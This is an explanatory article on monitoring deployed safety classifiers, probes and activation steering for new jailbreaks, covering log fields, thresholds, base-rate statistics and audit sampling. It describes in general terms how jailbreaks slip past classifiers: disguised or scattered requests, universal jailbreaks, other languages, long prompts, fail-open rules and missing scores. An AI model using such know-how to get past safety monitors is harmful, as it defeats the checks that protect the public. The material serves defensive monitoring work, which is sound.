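# Monitoring deployed safety classifiers and activation steering for new jailbreaks

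## Safety classifiers, activation steering and jailbreaks

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can explain how a vaccine works or find the flaw in a program. Some of the same knowledge would help someone build a weapon or break into a company's servers. Developers therefore train their models to refuse certain requests. People who want the help anyway look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold. Training alone has not been enough to stop them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that a model that refuses a direct harmful request may still comply when someone rephrases it or breaks it into steps.

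Companies add checks that do not depend on the model's own refusal. The usual check is a safety classifier, a separate model that scores how likely each exchange is to be harmful. An exchange is one user message and the model's reply, read in the context of the conversation. When the score passes a threshold, the system stops the reply or passes the exchange to a stricter check. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) lists monitoring among five current safeguard practices, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) includes both blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's defences.

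### The path of one exchange

When a user types a request into a coding assistant, a classifier can score the prompt before the model writes anything. That is enough for an openly harmful request, but for other attacks the classifier may also need to see the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, describes attacks that scatter a harmful question through harmless-looking material, so that the prompt seems innocent until the model starts to put the pieces together.

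The model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which are intermediate results used to predict the next word and are normally discarded. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight fixed in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters.

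A probe can give a new score at every token. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) shows one harmful request on which the score climbs from near zero over 19 tokens, and the system flags the conversation at the first token above the threshold. A single odd word can also make the score jump without good reason, so Anthropic's probe uses a running average that only a sustained rise triggers.

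How the operator connects the probe to the model also matters. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a software library that allows two arrangements. An inline probe can stop the reply before the next token. A probe that runs alongside the model adds no delay, but the user may receive some of the reply before the probe raises an alarm. An inline probe also needs a rule for when it does not finish in time. If the rule is to "fail open", the reply continues unchecked.

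*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests a cascade that starts with a probe, which needs little computation, and applies two thresholds to its score. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as harmful, and has a large language model decide the rest. Sending about 8% of cases to the larger model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the larger model alone, although the error bars were wide. A cascade is attractive because a false alarm from the probe can lead to some extra computing time instead of a refusal.

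A system can also use activation steering to try to change the model's output without stopping it. The activations at one token can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* explains that directions in this space often correspond to concepts a person would recognise. Steering moves the activations along one of these directions, whereas a linear probe only measures where they lie along it. One common way to find a useful direction, called a steering vector, is to take pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour, such as refusing and complying, and average the difference between their activations. In this example, adding the vector to the activations while the model writes pushes it towards refusal, and subtracting the vector pushes it towards compliance. The steering strength is how far the activations move along the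 vector at a given token.

*FineSteer* (2026) divides steering into two decisions, whether to steer on a given input and, if so, how to shift the activations. If a system sets the steering strength separately for each input, the operator can log that strength alongside the classifier's score.

Steering is less established than classification as a safeguard. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, has steered the very large model Kimi K2 Thinking in the middle of its reasoning, but as research and not to protect a public service. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors altered the success rate of jailbreaks, with larger effects in larger models, and led to more refusals of harmless prompts. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that even vectors added for innocent purposes, such as keeping replies in a fixed data format, can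 raise the risk of a jailbreak. Operators who use steering therefore also need to monitor its effects on safety.

A classifier can score a model's reply in batches as it appears, and it does this better when it can also see the prompt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of a reply about "food flavorings", which looks harmless until one reads the prompt that made the phrase a code for chemicals. In Anthropic's red-teaming, in which people try to break a system on its owner's behalf, separate classifiers for prompt and reply let through 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 queries. A single classifier that read both together let through 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, though the ratio is rough because the single classifier had only two failures.

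The score should also be able to fall again after a harmful request, because the model may respond with a refusal or safe advice, which there is no reason to block. Alfano and colleagues at the AI developer Reflection AI therefore trained their probe on separately labelled parts of each conversation. The probe still detected harmful requests more reliably than harmful help from the model.

Once the reply has been sent, checks no longer have to be fast. The operator can run a slower, stronger model over stored exchanges or give some of them to human reviewers. The procedure Alfano and colleagues used to make their training labels illustrates what slow review allows. A language model divides a conversation into distinct requests and actions, works through a fixed set of policy questions about each, and leaves the label blank where the possible answers disagree. Review at this stage comes too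 late to stop the reply, but it can show which attacks the live checks missed.

### Scores and thresholds

The scores in this table are invented. It shows five exchanges and what happens to each under two thresholds.

| Exchange | Harmful? | Score | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a lentil soup recipe | No | 0.01 | Passes | Passes |
| A student asks how nerve agents affect the body | No | 0.35 | Passes | Passes |
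| A user gets password-stealing software by presenting it as routine office work | Yes | 0.48 | Blocked | Passes (missed attack) |
| An administrator asks how to check her own network for weak passwords | No | 0.62 | Blocked (false alarm) | Passes |
| A user asks openly for password-stealing software | Yes | 0.94 | Blocked | Blocked |

At a threshold of 0.4, the system blocks both attacks and the honest administrator's question. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lets her question through, but also the attack disguised with a cover story. The true-positive rate (the share of harmful exchanges flagged) drops from two in two to one in two, while the false-positive rate (the share of harmless exchanges flagged) drops from one in three to zero. The disguised attack scores lower than the administrator's question, so no threshold sorts all five exchanges correctly, and doing so would require a better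 classifier.

Real classifiers behave the same way. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that an activation classifier caught 71.2% of jailbreaks at a threshold of 0.5 and 59.5% at 0.9. Alfano and colleagues tested two settings of their probe on 1,000 harmful cybersecurity requests and 750 harmless ones. The stricter setting for raising an alarm caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2% of the harmless ones, while the looser setting caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7%.

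The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how rare attacks are, since even a small false-positive rate on a huge volume of harmless traffic can produce more false alarms than there are attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates, with more weight on false alarms. A developer may instead give more weight to missed attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), for example, announced safeguards that would sometimes catch harmless requests.

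A threshold's false-positive rate changes with the traffic. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. At that threshold, the probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in a similar test set, but only 0.56% of a separate collection of ordinary coding sessions.

### Universal and single-use jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks get an answer to one question but fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a reusable strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a domain. Anthropic's testers had to use one strategy to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted only if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Universal jailbreaks are the greater worry because a serious project needs many answers, and inventing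 a new trick for each one is slow.

Reuse also gives defenders a pattern to look for. When an attacker uses the same jailbreak for different requests, the exchanges are likely to resemble one another in wording, structure or how their scores change, even if their subjects are unrelated. If the method spreads online, similar exchanges begin to arrive from otherwise unconnected accounts. A jailbreak used only once doesn't create this pattern, because it leaves a single unusual exchange among millions.

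The search for a universal jailbreak can also leave traces. In Anthropic's tests of the classifier that read prompt and reply together, the one universal jailbreak took about 100 hours to find, and nearly all of the 226,000 queries failed to produce a high-risk attack. Classifiers often flag such failed attempts. But monitoring should not rely too heavily on them, because red-teamers have little reason to hide, whereas a real attacker can practise on another system, or spread the work over many accounts, and arrive with a method that already works.

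### Silent failure

When a safety classifier misses an attack, it triggers no alert, unlike a web server that breaks down. The classifier returns a low score, as it would for a harmless request, the model completes its reply, and the log records an ordinary entry. Operators hear about false alarms far more often than missed attacks, because some of the people affected by false alarms complain, while someone whose jailbreak has just worked has no reason to report it.

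New jailbreaks are also hard to detect from the flag rate, the share of all exchanges that score above the threshold. Attacks are such a small part of traffic that the rate may hardly change when a new jailbreak gets through. If it does fall, attackers may have given up or found a way to avoid detection. Harmless changes in traffic also make the flag rate harder to interpret. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, so a probe could become less accurate if users start pasting in whole documents. Researchers call this kind of change in the traffic, and so in the scores, a distribution shift.

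A classifier can appear to work well while missing most jailbreaks. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that in its tests LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, detected 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. An operator who reviewed only the flagged exchanges would see plenty of real misuse correctly caught and none of the jailbreaks that had passed. The stronger probe of Alfano and colleagues has the same problem to a lesser degree. When they replayed recorded attacks that had beaten the model's own defences, the probe reduced the share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. Yet for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, at least one successful attack still went unflagged, even though the attacks had been developed without feedback from the probe.

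Further adversarial testing at Anthropic exposed the weaknesses of its earlier classifiers. In the company's bounty programme, no single jailbreak got a later two-stage system to answer all the questions in full detail, but experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks with automated tools and a good deal of effort. Such testing is indispensable, but it covers only the attacks that testers think to try. To find other attacks, an operator has to rely on the records of the live system.

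An operator therefore has to decide what to record about each exchange when nobody knows what the next jailbreak will look like. The operator also has to work out how to use those records to detect a change and help tell a new attack from a new habit among ordinary users. Finally, the operator has to decide how to act on a suspicion, for example by moving a threshold, while protecting the privacy of the people whose conversations produced the records.

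## What to record about each exchange

A new attack may leave no trace in logs that record only the signs of known attacks. It is therefore safer to record, for every exchange, what the safeguards measured, which settings they used and what the system then did. Nearly all of this is numbers and short labels, so the operator can keep it without keeping the conversation.

### A worked example

The invented record below describes the exchange from the earlier table in which a user gets password-stealing software by presenting the request as routine office work. In this example, a probe scores every exchange and sends those above 0.7 to a larger model, which acts as a second classifier. This exchange scored 0.48, so the larger model didn't check it. A steering vector also pushes the main model towards refusal, but too weakly to stop this attack.

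| Field | Entry | What it helps the operator find out | Needs stored text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:05 UTC | When did a change begin? | No |
| Versions | Main model 31, probe 14, second classifier 8, policy 6 | Did the traffic change, or did the safeguards? | No |
| Raw scores | Probe 0.48; second classifier blank ("not run") | How close did the exchange come to a flag at each stage? | No |
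| Thresholds | Probe 0.70; second classifier 0.50 | Would another setting have caught it? | No |
| Action | Full reply delivered | What did the user receive? | No |
| Harm category | Cybersecurity | Does a change affect only one kind of harm? | No |
| Steering | Refusal vector 3, layer 24, mean strength 0.4, peak 2.1 | How hard did the system push the model, and in which direction? | No |
| Language and length | English; prompt 210 tokens, reply 640 | Does a change affect only one language, or only long prompts? | No |
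| Identifiers | Exchange 5521, conversation 71c0, account 9f3a | Is this one persistent user or many? | No |
| Audit sample | Selected at a rate of 1 in 1,000; label pending | How many attacks do the classifiers miss? | Yes, until a reviewer has labelled it |

For a probe, the record should include the number that the system compares with the threshold, such as the highest running average in the reply. The action the system took should have its own field because the score doesn't always determine it. An alarm may come too late to stop the whole reply, and a system that fails open may deliver a reply unchecked.

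A steering strength is hard to interpret without the vector and layer, because the same strength may have a very different effect with another vector or at another layer. The strength can also vary from token to token, so the example gives both a mean and a peak. If the system always steers by the same amount, the strength field shows only that steering was on. The operator should record every vector in use, including those that only control the format of replies, since these can also affect safety.

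The language of each exchange is worth recording because a classifier may miss more attacks in some languages than in others. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), the language model GPT-4o mini, used as a safety classifier, flagged 41 of 49 harmful prompts in English but only 31 of the same 49 in Spanish. If attackers switch to Spanish, an overall flag rate could hide this difference. Prompt length is also worth recording, since probes can do poorly on long prompts.

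The account code in the table is a keyed pseudonym. The system makes it by combining the account number with a secret key and putting the result through a one-way function. The same account always gets the same code, so the operator can tell 300 unusual exchanges from one account apart from 300 from different accounts. Someone who steals the log can't work out the code for a known account without the key. The log still isn't anonymous, though. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the US standards agency NIST, cites a warning that timestamps and details of activity can help outsiders work out who is behind an identifier.

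The operator needs to record whether each exchange was selected for the audit sample, and the selection rate, in order to scale the reviewers' findings up to all traffic. Only the audit sample requires stored text, because a reviewer has to read an exchange to label it. The system can work out the category, language and length while the conversation is still in memory, and then discard the text.

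If a team discards the text of exchanges, it can't run a new classifier over last month's traffic or check whether suspicious exchanges from different accounts share the same wording. The team can still see from the numbers that something has changed and roughly where, but someone usually has to read a few exchanges to learn what it is.

### Scores for exchanges that pass

Detailed records should cover passed exchanges as well as flagged ones. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that harm the classifier misses is counted as passed traffic and leaves the number of blocks unchanged.

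Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and flags 2,000 of them at a threshold of 0.7. A new jailbreak then adds 300 successful attacks a day, all scoring between 0.45 and 0.50. The service still flags 2,000 exchanges, but if 500 a day normally score in that band, the number there rises to 800. An operator who stored only flagged exchanges would see no change, while one who also stored the scores of passed exchanges could see the increase and have some of the exchanges in that band reviewed. The increase may turn out to have a harmless cause, such as a new cybersecurity course.

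The same scores help the operator evaluate a different threshold. To find out how many more exchanges a threshold of 0.4 would have flagged yesterday, the operator can count those that scored between 0.4 and the current threshold of 0.7. Without these records, the operator would have to lower the live threshold to find out, which could block thousands of harmless requests.

Raw scores will not reveal every attack. A jailbreak that scores 0.01 is hidden among harmless exchanges, and a few hundred more exchanges at that level would be impossible to notice. To find evidence beyond the score, Sandoval and Topcu trained probes on the internal activations of three safety classifiers to estimate how likely each verdict was to be wrong. They used one probe for "safe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by missing harm, and another for "unsafe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by blocking something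 harmless.

The system reversed verdicts that were probably wrong. Across the three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had passed. A language model applying a written policy judged which items were harmful. Passed traffic can therefore contain evidence of harm that the classifier's score does not show. An operator who runs such a check should log its estimate as another score.

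Some commercial filters already label the traffic they let through. Microsoft describes a filter for its Azure cloud service that sorts content into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and rates the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. Content rated "safe" is labeled but never filtered. In an example response that Microsoft published, each category has one entry for severity and another for whether the filter acted. Another example shows a configuration that filters medium and high severity but lets low severity through.

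These labels are better than a record of blocks alone, and a customer who stores them could notice a rise in low-severity content that passed. But with only four levels, a new jailbreak could move exchanges from the bottom of the "safe" range to the top without changing their labels.

### Updates that look like attacks

A sudden jump in flags may come from a new version of the classifier rather than a change in what users send. Suppose the operator in the previous example installs a version that flags 0.35% of the same traffic instead of 0.2%. The daily count rises from 2,000 to 3,500 overnight, which looks like the start of an attack if the chart doesn't show version numbers.

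Differences of this size are plausible. Leong found that the standard deviation, or spread, of classifiers' scores on harmless prompts ranged from 0.066 to 0.153 across six variants, including copies of one classifier saved at different points in its training. If more scores lie far from the average, more harmless exchanges may cross a fixed threshold. The old threshold may therefore be wrong for the new version, and so may a reference window, the stored set of scores from normal traffic with which an alarm system compares recent ones.

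Recording the version lets the operator separate the two sets of scores, but it doesn't fully establish why they differ. An attack could begin on the day of an update, and the operator might dismiss it as a side effect of the update. The best protection is a period in which both versions score the same exchanges. The new version can run in shadow deployment, where it scores live traffic and the system logs its verdicts without acting on them. If the new version flags 3,500 exchanges while the old one still flags 2,000, the difference comes from the update, but if the old version's count rises too, something else has changed. This overlap is especially valuable when the operator keeps no text, because the operator can't rescore those exchanges later.

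The record should include the versions of the model and any steering vector, as well as the classifier's version. A probe's weights fit the activations of a particular model, so updating that model can change the probe's scores even when the probe stays the same. Sandoval and Topcu therefore refit their probes whenever they fine-tune the classifier whose activations the probes read. After a smaller repair that changes only the probes, they still recalibrate their drift monitor on fresh traffic. A new steering vector can also change a probe's scores if it alters the activations that the probe reads.

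Audit labels depend on the policy version. If the operator widens its definition of harmful cybersecurity help, reviewers will label more exchanges as harmful even if users' requests haven't changed. Without the version number, the operator could mistake that increase for growing misuse.

An operator who rents a model from another company may not control when it changes. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for software logs. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* has separate fields for the model the customer requested and the model that replied. In its example, the customer requests "gpt-4" and gets a reply from "gpt-4-0613". The second name is more useful for explaining a change in scores.

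When a language model acts as a classifier, its instructions and its token limit also belong in the version record. A change to either can alter the scores, and a token limit that is too low can prevent the model from producing a score.

### Missing and invalid scores

Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and these tokens usually count towards the limit on reply length. Leong asked three such models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rate the risk of 100 prompts, half of them harmful, from 0 to 1 and reply with only a number. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of the models returned any valid scores, because each used all 16 tokens on hidden reasoning and then returned an empty reply. With a limit of 500 tokens, o3 and o4-mini scored all 100 prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99, and the scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly.

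Leong then varied the token limit for o3. On simple harmless prompts, the model returned a valid score half the time with a limit of about 46 tokens and 90% of the time with about 59. On harmful prompts with a string of characters added to fool a classifier, it needed about 117 and 164 tokens to reach the same rates. These prompts differed from the harmless ones in length and in the added string as well as in being harmful, so the experiment doesn't show which difference made o3 reason for longer.

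Whatever the reason, a token limit between the two ranges would be particularly dangerous. At 80 tokens, o3 returned a valid score for only 13% of the harmful prompts, while the curve Leong fitted to the harmless ones implies a valid score nearly every time. An operator who tested this setup on ordinary traffic would think it worked, but the classifier would then fail mostly on attacks.

The damage from a missing score depends on what the software does with it. Leong's code turned empty replies into a score of 1.0, the highest possible risk. In the first tests, which limited replies to 16 tokens, 12 of 31 models therefore seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous, including the harmless ones. Leong at first suspected that training had made the models overcautious. But when ten models were rerun with a limit of at least 200 tokens, all ten gave the harmless prompts an average score of 0.0.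 If the code had turned empty replies into 0 instead, a live system with the 16-token limit would have let every attack through.

When the classifier returns no score and the software logs a default number instead, nobody can tell from that number whether the classifier made a judgement. Defaults of 1.0 can look like a wave of attacks, and defaults of 0 can look like a day without any.

Leong also found two stored scores, 5.0 and 1945.0, that came from errors in reading the models' replies. The analysis reduced both to 1.0, and each then counted as a false alarm on a harmless prompt. Reducing the scores hides errors like these, which are easy to spot in the raw data.

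A higher token limit did not fix every failure. In the repeat test, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave no valid scores for the ten harmful prompts, and o3-mini gave only one. Leong suggests that an empty reply might itself be usable as a warning sign, but did not test the idea. Relying on it would be unwise because some models also fail on harmless prompts; GPT-5 nano returned no score for 19 of 20.

A missing score therefore needs its own value in the log, outside the scale. The simplest solution is to leave the score blank and add a short reason, such as "not run", "empty", "timed out", "out of range" or "refused". These reasons call for different responses. In the worked example, the second classifier has no score because the probe never sent it the exchange, which is normal. An empty reply means the check failed. If a language model serves as the second classifier and refuses, Leong recommends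 treating the refusal as a sign of high risk and logging it separately.

The operator can then track the share of exchanges with a failed check by version and by language, as with the flag rate. To help find the cause, the operator can also record the token limit, the number of tokens used, and the reason the model stopped. OpenTelemetry's format has a field for each. In Leong's first test, these fields would have revealed the problem, because the model used all 16 tokens it was allowed.

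### What standards and official guidance ask for

There is no official list of fields to record. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops, attended by staff from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They found no trusted standards for monitoring AI systems in use, and one participant complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Their survey does not recommend a log format, but one problem it describes is that different parts of a system often keep separate logs. The exchange number in the worked example addresses this by letting the operator match the probe's record with those of the main model and the second classifier.

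International standards bodies are working on a general standard for AI logging. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) went to a vote as a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final-draft stage by June and that a European counterpart was at an earlier stage. Smith links both to Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which covers record-keeping for high-risk AI systems.

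OpenTelemetry's conventions are the closest match to the worked example, although they are still in development. One type of log entry describes a call to a model, with fields for the model names, the conversation, the token counts and any error. A second type records an evaluation of the model's output, with a numerical score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an error field. The label is useful because a score of 1 can be good in one system and bad in another. An operator could store a classifier's score this way and, if the classifier fails, record the error instead of a made-up score.

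Neither type of entry has a dedicated field for the threshold, the versions of the classifier and policy, the steering settings or the audit sample. An operator who recorded only the format's own fields could see that an exchange scored 0.48, but not whether that score was enough to block it that day. A Microsoft software package goes somewhat further by adding records specifically for safety checks. It attaches each record to the operation that the check protects and allows several checks in a chain, which suits a system with a probe and a second classifier.

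The existing formats are closer to the worked example in how they treat stored text. OpenTelemetry makes recording prompts and replies optional and warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information. *Azure OpenAI*, a guide from the log-search software company Elastic, explains that Azure's default logs also leave them out. Conversation text can still enter the log through the free-form explanation that OpenTelemetry recommends alongside each evaluation score, because a language model that explains why it flagged a conversation may well quote it. An operator who wants a log without conversation text should replace that explanation with a fixed set of reason codes.

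## What probability theory says about thresholds and rare attacks

A daily log shows how many exchanges a classifier flagged, but not how many of them were attacks. When attacks are rare, most flags are false alarms, even if the classifier is good.

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them attacks, and its classifier catches 80 of the 100. It flags 0.05% of all exchanges, or 5,000 a day. Only 80 of those are attacks, so the precision (the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful) is 1.6%. Reviewers who read every flagged exchange would go through about 62 for each attack they found.

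### Why most flags are false alarms

The other 4,920 flags are on harmless exchanges, a false-positive rate of 0.0492%, or about one in 2,000. This rate is low, but harmless exchanges outnumber attacks 100,000 to one.

The same reasoning works for any service. Let P be the prevalence (the share of all exchanges that are harmful), T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate. Flagged attacks make up P × T of all traffic and false alarms make up (1 − P) × F, so

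precision = (P × T) / (P × T + (1 − P) × F)

In the example, catching all 100 attacks would raise precision only to 2.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 3.1%. For half the flags to be attacks, the classifier could raise no more than 80 false alarms a day, or 8 per million harmless exchanges.

Network intrusion detection has the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to the alarms.

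Precision also depends heavily on what counts as harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as monitors, assumes that 8% of queries are malicious. At that prevalence, the classifier in the example would have 99% precision with the same error rates. A broad definition of misuse may well cover 8% of queries, but serious requests for help with a weapon are presumably far rarer.

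Flags with low precision are still useful. A flagged exchange in the example is 1,600 times as likely to be an attack as one drawn from all traffic, so a slower check makes sense. If a second classifier cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the attacks, about 121 flags would remain, 72 of them attacks. But the harmless exchanges that the first classifier flagged are probably harder to classify than average, so tests on ordinary traffic could overstate the second classifier's accuracy.

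### Estimating the number of attacks

An operator who knows both error rates can try to work backwards from the flag rate, Q, to the prevalence. The flag rate is the sum of flagged attacks and false alarms:

Q = P × T + (1 − P) × F

Solving for P gives

P = (Q − F) / (T − F)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct surveys for errors in a medical test. Subtracting F from Q removes the flags that would occur without any attacks. Dividing by T − F then accounts for the attacks that the classifier misses. With the example's numbers, the result is 0.00001, or 100 attacks among 10 million exchanges.

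To get that answer, the operator would have to know the false-positive rate almost perfectly, because that rate is so close to the flag rate. If the operator believed the false-positive rate was 0.048% instead of 0.0492%, the estimate would be 250 attacks instead of 100. At 0.050% the estimate would be zero, and at 0.051% it would be minus 125. Even if the operator labelled a million harmless exchanges to measure the false-positive rate, the estimate of 100 attacks would have a standard error of about 280.

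Medical surveys have the same difficulty. In an example from *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The false-positive rate came from a study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. If two had, the estimate would have been below zero. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that negative estimates are common and that the estimator doesn't account for uncertainty in the error rates, which is always present.

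The estimator also becomes unstable when the true-positive rate is close to the false-positive rate, because T − F is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can grow sharply. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case in which the automatic check on a coffee brand's ordering assistant flagged none of 100 test conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The check covered only technical failures and a few fixed rules, so its flag rate gave no information about other defects.

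New jailbreaks are a more basic problem because the operator can measure the true-positive rate only on known attacks. If a new method brings 1,000 attacks a day and the classifier catches none of them, the flag rate stays at about 0.05% and the estimate at about 100.

### Looking for missed attacks

Reviewers who read all 5,000 flags would find the same 80 attacks whether the classifier had missed 20 others or 20,000. Someone has to label exchanges that the classifier passed to find out how many attacks it missed.

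Medical researchers use the term verification bias for the error that comes from checking mostly positive results. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an imaginary cancer scan of 500 patients. Doctors take biopsies from 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50. They take biopsies from only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. If biopsies of all 500 patients found cancer at the same rates, there would be about 67 cancers among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans. The scan would then have caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

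This correction uses inverse-probability weights. If reviewers label one exchange in ten from some group, each labelled exchange counts as ten. The weights let the operator use a stratified sample, which covers some groups more heavily than others. With a plain random sample, reviewers who labelled 10,000 passed exchanges a day would find one of the 20 missed attacks only about once in 50 days.

The table shows one possible plan for the example service, with a flagging threshold of 0.7.

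| Score | Exchanges a day | Attacks among them | Share labelled | Attacks found on an average day | Each counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 (flagged) | 5,000 | 80 | 1 in 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 20,000 | 15 | 1 in 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Below 0.4 | 9,975,000 | 5 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.0025 | 2,000 |

The plan needs about 9,500 labels a day. If reviewers find 8 attacks among the flagged exchanges and 3 in the middle group, weighting gives estimates of 80 and 15. The estimated true-positive rate is 80 out of 95, or 84%, compared with a real rate of 80%. About once in 400 days, reviewers would also find an attack in the lowest group, which would add 2,000 to the estimated number of attacks. The estimate is right on average over many days, but it can be far off on a single day.

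A clean sample from the lowest group is also weak evidence. When a random sample of *n* exchanges contains no attacks, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For the roughly 5,000 exchanges labelled in this group, that limit is 6,000 attacks a day. A month of clean samples would lower it to 200 a day, if traffic stayed the same. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which develops limits of this kind, requires the operator to fix the classifier and the audit rules before looking at the labels. Otherwise the operator could pick a threshold because it happened to do well on the sample.

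*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a weighted sample to estimate each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Content with a high risk score is more likely to enter the sample, which increased the share of violations in it by 6 to 11 times for the same number of labels. Every item still has some chance of selection, and a chat service would need the same rule to find jailbreaks that score near zero.

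The weights correct for the scores' influence, so poor scores make the estimates less precise but don't bias them. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a severe loss of accuracy in the scores, the estimates remained right on average, but their margin of error grew by 63%. The setting that relied most heavily on the scores made the margin almost three times as wide as the usual setting did, because a few items with very large weights dominated the results.

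The weights have to match the real chances of selection. In simulations in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), estimates of the true-positive rate from unweighted labels were 43 percentage points too low on average. Correct weights reduced the error to 3 points, though single estimates still varied widely. When the chance of selection depended on the true label and the weights ignored this, the estimates were 23 points too high. An operator could make a similar mistake by adding suspicious exchanges to the sample by hand and then treating them as random draws.

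Labelling mistakes also matter, especially if a language model does most of the labelling, as at Pinterest. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one item in 1,000 breaks the rules, a labeller with a false-positive rate of only 0.1% will flag about as many harmless items as real violations. Attacks in the example are 100 times rarer than these violations, so people would have to check the attacks the model reports. Similarly, when Pinterest's estimate jumps, it relabels the sample and sends the most influential violations to experts before accepting the rise as real.

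### Blocked exchanges

If the system blocks a request before the model answers, reviewers can label the prompt, but they have no reply to judge and can't tell whether the model would have refused anyway.

Payment companies have a similar problem, because they can't see whether a payment they blocked was fraudulent. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains how Stripe, an online payments company, lets through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block, to see which turn out to be fraud. In one invented example, a model would block 100,000 of a million payments, but Stripe lets 5,000 of those through and 4,000 prove fraudulent. Because Stripe let through one in 20, each of those frauds counts as 20, for an estimated total of 80,000. Another 10,000 frauds scored too low to block, so the model catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Manapat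 recommends letting through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none with the highest scores.

An AI company can't responsibly do this with requests for help with a weapon. It could instead have the model answer a random sample of blocked requests, withhold the replies from users and have reviewers judge them. This would use extra computing power and create harmful text that the company has to guard. It also wouldn't show what the users would have asked next.

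Stripe also has the advantage that cardholders eventually dispute many of the frauds it misses. Successful jailbreaks rarely lead to complaints, so an AI company needs audit labels for the exchanges it allows as well as for those it blocks.

### Thresholds based on costs

An operator that can estimate how likely an exchange is to be harmful can set a threshold by weighing the two kinds of error. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard rule. Let *x* be the probability that an exchange is harmful, A the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed attack. Blocking the exchange has an expected cost of (1 − *x*) × A, because it is a mistake only if the exchange is harmless. Letting it pass has an expected cost of *x* × M. If correct decisions cost nothing, blocking is the better choice when *x* is above

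A / (A + M)

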